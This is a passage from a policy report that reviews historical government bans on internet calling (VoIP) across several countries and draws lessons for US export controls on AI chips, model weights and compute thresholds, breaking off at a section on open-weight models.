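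Some of the increase must come from the mobile internet shutdowns, when even an unblocked app would have been useless. The block now also covers messages, which explains the rise in text messages better than a restriction on calls alone would. Operators earn nothing extra from calls included in a customer's monthly plan, so the companies that lobbied for the block may have regained traffic without regaining much revenue.

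## How many bans ended, and why

The best available count suggests that most bans on internet calls did not end as quickly as Panama's port blocking, which lasted a month, or Morocco's block on calling apps, which lasted about ten months. Biggs compiled ITU data on 191 countries for 2004 to 2009. Over that period, the number of countries that banned VoIP fell from 80 to 49, while the number that expressly allowed it doubled from 46 to 92.

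### The ITU count

| Legal position of VoIP | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 80 | 71 | 64 | 58 | 53 | 49 |
| Closed | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| No framework | 57 | 51 | 46 | 42 | 39 | 39 |
| Allowed | 46 | 59 | 69 | 79 | 88 | 92 |

A "closed" country either licensed only the incumbent to provide VoIP, or let telephone companies use it among themselves but not sell it to the public. A country with "no framework" had no specific rules on VoIP, and the ITU treated such countries as tolerating it. These categories mostly record who could sell calls. China, for example, counted as closed in 2009, although people there could call from one computer to another.

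The number of bans fell from 80 to 49 in five years, a drop of 39 per cent. That is an average compound fall of about 9 per cent a year, and at that rate the number would halve in about seven years.

These are net figures, so a new ban in one country cancels out a repeal in another. At least ten other countries would have had to introduce bans for most of the original 80 to have ended by 2009. That is unlikely, because countries were generally moving towards legalisation, so most of the original bans were probably still in force in 2009.

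The number of bans fell more slowly each year, by nine in the first year and then by seven, six, five and four. A steady decline of 9 per cent a year would have left about 11 bans in 2024, but the slowdown suggests that more remained.

Some of the countries that left the "banned" row changed very little. In January 2007 Armenia's regulator upheld the telephone company Armentel's monopoly over VoIP and let it block competitors, according to the VON Coalition (2007). Hundreds of owners and employees of VoIP firms protested in the capital. Yet the ITU series lists five bans in Europe and the former Soviet republics in 2004, including Armenia's, and only one in 2007. Armenia had probably moved from "banned" to "closed", which did little for Armentel's competitors. The total number of countries in the two categories fell from 88 to 60, or by 32 per cent.

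| Region | Bans in 2004 | Bans in 2009 | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 35 | 24 | 31% |
| Arab states | 15 | 9 | 40% |
| Asia-Pacific | 16 | 9 | 44% |
| Americas | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| Europe and former Soviet republics | 5 | 1 | 80% |

The regional figures for 2004 add up to 79, one short of the world total. By 2009 sub-Saharan Africa had nearly half of the world's remaining bans, and 24 of the 42 countries the ITU covered there still had one. Belarus was the only European country that still had a ban.

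A count of countries gives Belarus the same weight as the United States. By late 2000, more than three quarters of international telephone traffic started in countries that had liberalised internet telephony, according to a draft ITU report. The bans therefore covered a fairly small share of the world's outgoing international calls. They mattered more for incoming calls, since many incumbents wanted to protect their revenue from calls from those liberalised countries.

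### Later counts

The next usable figures come from a 2015 ITU table, which Verizon attached to its letter to the Indian regulator. In Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 40 economies let individuals use VoIP. In 2009 Biggs had counted 26 of 39 in the region as allowing or tolerating it. The similar totals are not good evidence that progress stalled, because the two counts were based on different questions and some of the answers in the 2015 table date from as early as 2005.

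Not all of the 15 economies outside the 25 had bans. Six gave no answer. The other nine include New Zealand, which has a "no" entry from 2005. But Biggs describes a fast-growing VoIP market there, under the same rules as ordinary telephony. New Zealand was probably answering a related question, whether it had special rules for VoIP.

A "yes" answer can also mislead. The Maldives counts as allowing individuals to use VoIP, but according to a note, it did not yet allow commercial use. Oman also answered yes, though it was still blocking outside calling services a year later.

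The ITU still records whether countries let individuals use VoIP. This is one of 50 indicators in its *ICT Regulatory Tracker 2007-2024* (2026), which covers 194 countries and draws on governments' own answers and desk research. The tracker combines the indicators into broad scores for the quality of regulation, and readers cannot work out the number of bans from those scores.

Mobile Ecosystem Forum's *Global Messaging Bans* (2025) is more recent but has a different scope, listing restrictions on Skype and WhatsApp alongside bans on TikTok and LinkedIn, and mixing temporary measures with permanent ones. The reasons it records are mostly political. For example, Pakistan's Sindh province acted against Viber, WhatsApp and Skype in October 2013 during anti-terror operations, and Myanmar's military government restricted apps after the 2021 coup. Nobody seems to have published a count for 2025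 or 2026 that is comparable with the ITU's series.

### The seven cases compared

The seven cases cover eight countries, because India and Bangladesh regulated the same control point in different ways.

| Country | Forbidden | Control point | Main motive | Legal substitute | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing; carriers asked for a ban on calling software | Developer (proposed) | Protecting carriers from competition | None needed | No ban | Software stayed free; connected providers got telephone duties |
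| Panama | Traffic on 24 ports | Network | Incumbent's exclusive rights; call tax | Ordinary paid calls | 31 days in 2002 | Supreme Court suspended it |
| India | All internet calls, then internet providers' links to Indian numbers | Provider, then gateway | Telephone revenue; licence fees | From 2002, calls between computers and to foreign numbers | Full ban 1995 to 2002; narrower rule since | Full ban ended with the monopoly |
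| Bangladesh | Unlicensed delivery of foreign calls | Gateway | Revenue; monitoring | Licensed gateways | Since at least 2000 | Continues, with a large illegal trade |
| China | Unlicensed calls to telephone numbers; later, apps that broke local rules | Provider, network, distributor | Carriers' revenue, then surveillance | Domestic apps | Since 1998, in changing forms | Continues |
| Morocco | Calls inside apps | Network | Operators' revenue | Ordinary paid calls | About ten months in 2016 | Regulator lifted it |
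| UAE | Unlicensed internet calls of any kind | Provider and network | Protecting two operators; probably interception | Approved apps; company networks | Policy since 2006 | Continues, with exceptions |
| Russia | Calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, then the apps themselves | Network | Control of communications; fraud was the stated reason | Max | Since August 2025 | Continues |

The two measures that ended within a year, in Panama and Morocco, left people with ordinary paid calls as the main legal alternative. India, China, the UAE and Russia left people some cheap or free way to talk over the internet, and their restrictions lasted longer or are still in force. This suggests that a cheap or free online substitute helps a ban last.

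Eight countries are too few to be sure that substitutes explain which bans lasted. Panama also had a court willing to act, and Morocco had an election in which parties promised to restore calls. Bangladesh does not fit the pattern well, since its restriction has lasted for more than 25 years even though its licensed gateways saved callers no money. Substitutes probably matter most when a block affects calls that much of the public already makes.

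### Monopolies that ran out

Many of the bans the ITU counted began as a result of telephone monopolies rather than decisions about the internet. Del Bianco explains in *Voices Past*, a 2006 law review article, that dozens of countries had given one company, usually state-owned, the sole right to provide voice service. Anyone else who offered VoIP there was breaking the law by default. Such a ban could end when the monopoly did, without anyone changing their mind about VoIP.

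The timing in several countries fits the idea that bans protected telephone monopolies. India legalised some internet calls as it ended VSNL's monopoly, and Panama's regulator had no exclusive right left to enforce after 2002. South Africa legalised VoIP in 2005 as part of a wider opening of its market, according to Biggs. In Africa, 36 of 54 countries and territories forbade VoIP in early 2007, and 30 of those 36 had only one international gateway, the VON Coalition reported. This overlap would mean more if we also knew how many of the 18 places that did not forbid VoIP had only one gateway.

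In the Caribbean, a contract could hold back a government that wanted change. Many governments there considered cheap calls vital to tourism and banking, but had signed exclusive agreements with Cable & Wireless. In June 2008 the company warned Antigua and Barbuda that lifting its restriction on VoIP before passing a new telecommunications law would violate the company's exclusive rights. According to the ITU's 2015 table, competition in the country's international calls began in 2012, when licensed operators could start providing them by VoIP.

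Opening a market can also delay legalisation. A government that plans to sell a second telephone licence will get a better price if the buyer does not have to compete with VoIP companies. Biggs suggests this is partly why Egypt was slow to fully legalise VoIP for homes. Expiring monopolies cannot explain what happened in Morocco, where three operators were already competing when the block began.

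### Incumbents that adopted VoIP

The dates do not support a simple version of another common explanation, that telephone companies stopped fighting VoIP once they used it themselves. Around 2004, 20 to 25 per cent of Africa's incumbents were already carrying some of their international traffic by VoIP, but 35 of the 42 sub-Saharan countries still banned it. An incumbent that carries calls by VoIP while still charging the old prices has even more reason to keep competitors out.

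Cable & Wireless invested in internet telephony while also resisting it. By October 2000 it was spending more than $2 billion on a global network that would carry calls by VoIP, according to the draft ITU report. Two years later Panama blocked internet calls to protect the company's exclusive rights. In the Caribbean, the company resisted internet calling for years and launched its own service, Netspeak, only after competitors and mobile phones had transformed the market.

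Bahrain's incumbent, Batelco, was also late to sell VoIP. In the four and a half years before July 2008, VoIP took 60 per cent of the country's international minutes and about 40 per cent of the revenue. Batelco launched its own VoIP service that October. In both places the incumbent began selling VoIP in response to competition, so its entry cannot have been what first opened the market.

Adoption made it impractical to ban internet telephony itself. Traditional telephone lines peaked at 1.22 billion in 2006 and had fallen to 407 million by the end of 2024, according to TeleGeography's *The last call for landline telephony not yet*, and VoIP lines now outnumber them. People replaced many of the old lines with mobiles, but much of the remaining fixed telephony uses VoIP, which governments once banned. A state that wants to restrict internet calls today has to specify which companies or apps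 it means.

### Falling income and prices

A ban that protects income loses its purpose when the income disappears. Ghana Telecom's earnings from international calls fell by about two thirds, from $42 million in 1998 to $14.4 million in 2002, and some industry experts blamed VoIP, email and text messages. Fintel, which had a monopoly on Fiji's international calls, lost 40 per cent of its revenue between 2000 and 2004. Fiji published a VoIP policy in June 2007 and licensed its first specialist VoIP company that November.

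VoIP may not have caused all of this. Settlement rates were falling in the same years, which would have reduced these companies' income even without internet calls.

Lost income can also lead a government to block internet calls or raise call prices. Morocco's regulator blocked calling apps after call volumes had fallen, and Ghana later raised the price of incoming calls. A government seems more likely to end a ban when it expects to lose the income anyway or has found another way to collect it, as Panama did by taxing VoIP like other international calls.

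The feared losses did not always come immediately. In New Caledonia the incumbent, OPT, introduced a cheaper internet calling service in November 2006 after legal challenges involving a local internet provider. Its total income from fixed telephony fell by less than 1 per cent a year in 2006 and 2007, because new subscriptions made up for most of the loss on calls. The larger drop came in late 2008, when the financial crisis led customers to switch to the cheaper service.

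### Evasion

Widespread evasion weakened the case for a ban but did not always end the ban. In Bangladesh, illegal operators captured a large part of the market for foreign calls, and the state licensed some companies and raided others. China banned unauthorised internet calls in 1998, but according to Del Bianco the technology still thrived in the south. The government then let its own carriers sell internet calls.

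Del Bianco argues that VoIP companies' success in taking customers from incumbents in many developing countries helped push governments to open their markets and lower their prices. This is plausible, because a government earns nothing from calls it cannot detect but can tax a licensed company. On this account, evasion helped end bans only indirectly and slowly. A government could also respond to evasion by improving its enforcement, as Russia did after it failed to block Telegram in 2018.

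### Trade agreements, courts and businesses

Trade commitments probably did more to end bans through general market reform than through complaints about VoIP. The World Trade Organization's 1997 agreement on basic telecommunications encouraged governments to privatise their telephone companies and adopt competition rules, Del Bianco writes. The VON Coalition later invoked these commitments when it asked the US government to act against bans, but there was little sign of quick success. It complained about Oman in 2006, and in March 2007 Oman's regulator extended its enforcement to internet cafes, with penalties of up to two years in prison. In its 2007 filing, the coalition noted that China's restrictions had not changed since the previous year's report.

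Courts mattered in a few countries. Panama's Supreme Court stopped the port blocking within weeks, but Bangladesh's High Court had the opposite effect by halting the award of VoIP licences. In October 2006, Chile fined Telefónica Chile, one of its main telephone companies, nearly $1 million for breaking competition law by blocking VoIP calls. But the Chilean authorities, like those in the Madison River case in the United States, were protecting a market that was already open, so neither case shows a court or regulator overturning a national ban.

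Demand from businesses often led to exemptions, which reduced the pressure for full legalisation, as in the UAE. By 2009, Ghana also let companies use wholesale VoIP.

The end of monopolies is the best-supported explanation for the fall in the ITU's count. It fits the timing in several countries and applies to the many bans that existed only because of monopoly law. Evasion and falling income then made it less attractive to replace those bans with new ones. But all of these changes happened together. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of countries with commercial broadband rose from 133 to 182, which increased demand for internet calls and made them harder to prevent. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know when each country's ban, monopoly and high call prices ended, and how many illegal calls people were making.

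### Stopping, reducing and delaying calls

Whether a ban succeeded depends on whether the government wanted to stop internet calls, reduce them, or delay them while telephone companies still had income to protect.

None of the bans in the seven cases stopped every forbidden call. Even in countries with harsh enforcement, people were still willing to break the law, and the authorities had to keep pursuing them. The UAE sentenced two people to three months in jail in 2001 for setting up equipment to route internet calls. In 2007 four Kuwaiti government bodies were raiding houses and shops that they suspected of providing VoIP, the VON Coalition reported, and the country's internet providers were blocking websites that sold it.

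Bans probably reduced the number of internet calls. Biggs cites an estimate by Budde Research that unlicensed companies carried at least 10 per cent of international calls in almost every African country in 2007. In Bahrain, where competitors could sell VoIP legally, its share was 60 per cent. The gap does not measure the effect of the bans, because the African figure is a minimum and Bahrain is a small, rich country where more people had internet access. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The size of Africa's illegal market varied with the severity of the penalties, and Russians made many more ordinary telephone calls after the government restricted WhatsApp and Telegram.

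The VON Coalition tried to show that blocking raised an incumbent's profits. It reported that after the UAE's ban, Etisalat's quarterly profit reached $403 million, 30 per cent more than a year earlier, and that the increase in the fourth quarter was 41 per cent. These figures are weak evidence, because Etisalat operated in 16 markets by early 2008 and the growth could have come from any of them. In January 2008, its chief executive said that VoIP would probably not have a huge net effect on the company.

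Some governments wanted only to delay internet telephony. In July 2001 the Philippine regulator announced that only licensed telephone companies could offer VoIP for the next five years, which excluded about 160 internet providers. The telephone companies needed time to earn back what they had spent on their networks, according to Philstar's *NTC bans Internet telephony by ISPs for 5 years* (2001). The regulator planned to open the business afterwards and did not intend to interfere with calls between computers. "The technology (Internet telephony) is coming and we cannot avoid it," said Commissioner Eliseo Rio. The regulator had not yet issued the formal rule, so the announcement is evidence of what it intended, not of how well the delay worked.

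Ghana Telecom's figures can illustrate what a delay might be worth. Its international income fell from $42 million in 1998 to $14.4 million in 2002. If the rate of decline was steady, income fell by 23.5 per cent a year and came to about $90 million over the four years after 1998. If stricter enforcement had halved that rate, the company would have earned about $124 million, or $34 million more. Its yearly income would still have fallen by 39 per cent by 2002, and people would still have been making illegal calls. The ban would have succeeded from the company's point of view, although callers would have paid most of the extra money and the government would have had to pay for enforcement.

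### Famous cases and unenforced laws

The best-known bans are unrepresentative. Panama's attracted attention because it was abrupt and technically clumsy, and Morocco's because millions of people lost something they used every day. Most of the 24 bans still in place in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009 received far less coverage. The seven cases here also come from countries that left good records, so the share of them that ended cannot be used to estimate the share of all bans that ended.

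The ITU's count has a different weakness because it classifies laws, which did not always match practice. Several Latin American countries, including Colombia, Mexico and Peru, required a licence to sell VoIP but often did not enforce the rule. Belize had legalised VoIP, but in practice only the incumbent could offer it, and the company was reportedly blocking other services. Mauritania issued licences in 2006, but three years later no operator had launched a service. Biggs lists Saudi Arabia among the countries that tolerated VoIP in 2009. However, the VON Coalition had described a ban and active blocking there in 2007, and the government lifted its block on calling apps only in 2017.

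Some of these errors raise the ITU's count of bans and others lower it, so the total could be too high or too low. They also mean that a repeal on paper may have changed nothing for callers, and that some bans had stopped mattering years before a government repealed them.

### Findings on telephony

1. Most of the bans that existed in 2004 were probably still in force in 2009. Nobody knows how many remain in 2026, because no later count uses the same categories.
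2. The end of telephone monopolies is the best-supported reason for the decline. Many bans were a by-product of monopoly law and ended with it.
3. Evasion seldom ended a ban by itself. It reduced the income that a ban protected, and governments responded in some cases by licensing VoIP and in others by enforcing the ban more strictly.
4. Incumbents could use VoIP for years while the law kept competitors from selling it.
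5. No government in the seven cases stopped all forbidden calls, but a ban could still pay for itself, from an incumbent's point of view, by slowing the loss of income for a few years.
6. Restrictions tended to last longer where people had a legal way to make cheap or free internet calls and businesses had exemptions. This rests on few cases, and Bangladesh only partly fits.
7. The spread of VoIP did not put an end to new restrictions. Russia began blocking calls in 2025, when control over communications mattered more to it than telephone revenue.

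## What the cases suggest about export controls on AI

The telephone bans stopped people at home from using a service, whereas export controls stop domestic suppliers from sending things abroad. A government can fine or jail the supplier, but it usually has no power over the foreign buyer and cannot put filters on the buyer's network.

Moroccans who lost WhatsApp calls could boycott the operators and vote. Foreigners who cannot buy a chip can't boycott or vote in the exporting country, so pressure to relax an export control comes mostly from the sellers. The sellers also have less reason to enforce the control than telephone companies had to enforce the call bans. Etisalat and Maroc Telecom blocked calls that competed with their own, while a chip company loses sales by obeying the rules and still gets paid if a buyer secretly passes the chips on. Bangladesh's mobile operators were in a position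 similar to the chip company's, since they earned the price of a local call each time a SIM box used their network.

### The rules in December 2026

American rules matter most because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. The rules also cover many chips that other countries make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800.

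China can buy some of these chips. On 15 January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on BIS's measure of processing performance and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

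Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent chips in another country without a licence. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

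That rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The limit equals about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

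| What a supplier wants to provide | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker chips to China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the supplier meets the conditions |
| Faster chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company |
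| Chips for a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence |
| Model weights, secret or published | No licence requirement specific to weights |

The requirement for the five countries in the table is new, and BIS justified it by citing the risk of diversion to China. In July, BIS (2026) had eased other export controls on the UAE as a close partner but, with some exceptions, kept its licence requirement for advanced chips there.

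### Chips and smuggling

Chips are much easier to control than calling software. Few companies make them, nobody can download a copy, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. In these respects chips resemble the gateways that India and Bangladesh controlled. But a smuggled chip can work for years after one delivery, whereas a SIM box has to bring in every call separately, and the authorities can stop the business by seizing the box.

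Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers deliver to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which prosecutors said workers had relabelled with the name of a fictitious company. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, or 4 per cent of the central estimate for 2024. Even a large prosecution may therefore cover only a small part of the trade.

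The most prominent current case concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). In December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). The indictment alleges that Shao acted on Megaspeed's behalf (Scripps News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). No court has tested the charge. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

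Some buyers may not have needed to smuggle chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed, and they had some grounds, because BIS had first imposed such a requirement in October 2023. But the government had since announced and then abandoned a broader set of rules, and Morrison Foerster notes that this left the status of some earlier guidance unclear.

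How much smuggling the United States can tolerate depends on what it wants the controls to do. The controls of 2022 and 2023 were based on a judgement that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small quantities of advanced chips. If the aim is to deny them those chips, 10,000 smuggled chips may be far too many. A later aim was to keep China from building clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Controls can serve that aim despite some smuggling, just as a telephone company could profit from a ban that some callers evaded.

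Remote access is harder to control because the chips never move. A company in Shanghai that rents computers in Malaysia is like a caller in Dubai who uses a VPN server abroad. However, a data centre's operator has to bill its customers and can ask who owns them. The answer may be false, just as the registered owner of a SIM card in Bangladesh may have nothing to do with the SIM box. The rule adds up a customer's use across linked data centres, but it seems to let a customer rent 11 million TPP from each of several unconnected companies. Splitting the chips up this way would be more of a problem for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, than for running many copies of a trained one.

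### The 2025 control on model weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025 as part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter had to work through four questions:

1. Has the developer published the weights? If so, the exporter needs no licence.
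2. Did training use at least 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning? If not, the exporter needs no licence.
3. Could a developer match the best published model with fewer operations than this model used? If not, the exporter needs no licence.
4. Where does the recipient have its headquarters? A company from the United States or one of 18 listed partners could receive the weights under security conditions, except in China and other embargoed countries. For most other recipients, BIS would presume that it should refuse.

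Because of the third question, the rule did not restrict secret models that were no better than what anyone could download. The rule restricted only the transfer of the weights, so people abroad could keep using American models over the internet.

BIS set the limit at 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them "would be ineffective". It wanted strict controls on models above the limit because a single diverted copy could spread anywhere. This standard is much harder to meet than the one for chips, since smuggling 1 per cent of a chip shipment gives the buyer only 1 per cent of its computing power, while stealing one copy of the weights gives the thief the whole model.

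The telephone cases offer little guidance on secret weights. Skype's makers wanted everyone to have their program, whereas a company with closed weights already has a strong commercial reason to guard them. An export licence can add security requirements and stop the company from storing copies in risky places, but it does not deter foreign spies from stealing the weights. Published weights resemble Skype much more closely, because a state cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

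The rule was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally removed the control on weights in the November 2026 rule.

### How a compute threshold ages

BIS used the number of computing operations in training as a proxy for what a model could do. Caputo (2025) explains that this proxy appealed to regulators while developers were improving models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Scaling required scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and its results were roughly predictable. But the proxy becomes less reliable over time, because the same number of operations produces a better model each year as researchers improve their methods.

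Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then fitted this equation:

C = k × log(F) + b

C is the model's capability and F is the number of training operations. The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra computing, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the operations needed for the same capability fall by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The researchers found Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which gives a factor of about 5.9.

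| Time after the first model | Operations needed at no improvement | At sixfold a year | At fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Three years | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^20 |

The outer columns show the ends of the researchers' range, which is wide because they could estimate k from only three families of models. The central rate is uncertain, but it would quickly make a fixed threshold obsolete. At that rate, a developer in November 2026, when BIS removed the control on weights, could match a 10^26-operation model from January 2025 with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

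The threshold for renting chips will become less effective in the same way. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If a customer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10^26 operations take more than ten years. At the sixfold rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would take about 21 months on the same chips a year from now, and three and a half months a year after that. The limit now rules out training the largest models, but by late 2028 it could permit training models as capable as today's largest.

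A company could get around Panama's list of 24 ports by changing its port numbers, but a compute threshold is harder to avoid. A developer has to find better methods or accept a weaker model. Regulators can also revise the threshold, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended, along with adding other measures. But a regulator who lowers it every year to keep up with better methods will eventually be regulating ordinary companies and university laboratories.

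One alternative is to measure the result of training instead of the computing power it uses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on voluntary limits on development, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers could not avoid such a limit by making pretraining more efficient, because that lowers the loss too. But Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. An export authority that adopted the proposal would also need a way to check each company's measurements. The 2025 rule had let exporters classify their own models.

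### Encryption controls in the 1990s

American export controls on encryption are a closer precedent than the telephone bans, because they were meant to keep software from leaving the country. In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could sell it freely at home but needed a licence to export it. From 1992 they could export mass-market programs fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

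Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

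The limits on key length and training operations both stayed fixed while technology improved, but with opposite effects. Faster computers made exportable encryption less useful to customers, so the key-length limit became stricter in practice. The limit on training operations becomes more lenient, because better training methods make the models below a compute threshold more powerful. Encryption companies therefore had increasing reason to complain as their limit aged, whereas AI companies have less.

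The best-known evasion involved PGP, a free encryption program that Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild a later version legally. This method would not work for a large AI model, because a trillion weights, printed 5,000 to a page, would fill 200 million pages.

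Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued over the controls in 1995 after the State Department required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district judge ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and a panel of appeals judges agreed in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did. The case therefore set no binding precedent, even for source code. Model weights would be harder to defend on the same grounds, because the panel had stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read weights that way.

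In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review. People could post source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuit contributed to this change, but so did years of lobbying by software companies that were losing foreign customers and needed strong encryption for online commerce.

The controls had still affected ordinary users for most of a decade. Netscape offered 128-bit encryption in its American browser and 40-bit encryption in its export version, and many people abroad used the export version, though determined users could get PGP. Similarly, most Skype users in China accepted TOM-Skype although other versions existed. The controls also weakened security long after their repeal. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export" keys, which let attackers break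 connections between modern browsers and servers.

### Is a delay worth having?

Export controls could be justified even if they only delay a rival. BIS argued in January 2025 that spreading the most advanced models in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop protections before the next. A delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders use it to fix software that a new model can attack. The value of delay was easier to calculate in the telephone cases because it was mostly extra revenue for an incumbent.

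The best current evidence of a large gap in computing comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Our latest work*, it estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

If training methods improve by a factor of g each year and spread to both sides, a developer with a fraction s of the leader's computing power can match the leader's current result after log(1/s) / log(g) years. With s at 0.07 and g at 6, that is about a year and a half. With g at 50, it is eight months. The calculation assumes that both developers train for the same length of time and that the smaller one gets no more chips. It also compares two data centres rather than two countries, and Chinese developers have other data centres and can use American chips. The result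 suggests that a chip shortage could delay a given capability by months or a few years, and that the leader would have moved further ahead by then.

The estimate cannot show how much of the gap comes from export controls. China would probably have had trouble matching Nvidia's chips even without the controls, although American restrictions on chip-making machinery have made this harder.

The main objection to export controls is that they encourage foreigners to build their own substitutes. In the telephone cases, a domestic substitute such as Russia's Max or the UAE's BOTIM helped a ban last, because people had less reason to demand the forbidden service. But a foreign substitute weakens an export control, because once buyers can get something equally good elsewhere, the control costs the exporter sales without denying the buyers anything. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University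 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. Some of these would have existed anyway, but American companies had a good argument that the rules were giving their market to competitors.

For chips, the best evidence for this objection is the same Huawei data centre, which shows that Chinese companies can build large AI sites without American processors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. But Huang had an interest in easing the controls, and a company that cannot sell its best products will lose market share even if its rivals have not improved. China had been subsidising its chip industry through a national fund since 2014, eight years before the United States introduced the current controls. The controls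 probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and a stronger reason to invest, but nobody has shown by how many years this sped up their progress.

Substitutes for chips should take longer to develop than substitutes for encryption did. A small team could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, but making an advanced chip requires factories and machines that only a few companies can supply. The United States and some of its allies restrict those as well.

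The January 2026 rule is a compromise between the two arguments, since it lets American companies compete for Chinese customers but holds back their fastest chips. The volume limit may be too high to preserve much of the delay. If American customers had received a hypothetical one million H200s, the seller could apply to send 500,000 to China, more than three times the central estimate of all the chips that smugglers took there in 2024.

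## What the cases suggest about restricting open-weight models

In December 2026, American law generally let developers publish model weights and let American companies use those weights even if the developer was Chinese. The restrictions in force applied to particular users, such as the Pentagon. Officials and legislators who wanted more restrictions worried that American businesses would come to depend on Chinese models, and that criminals or hostile states would use a powerful open-weight model from any country to do harm. A good American open-weight model would reduce the dependence but could make the misuse worse.

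### Rules in force and proposals

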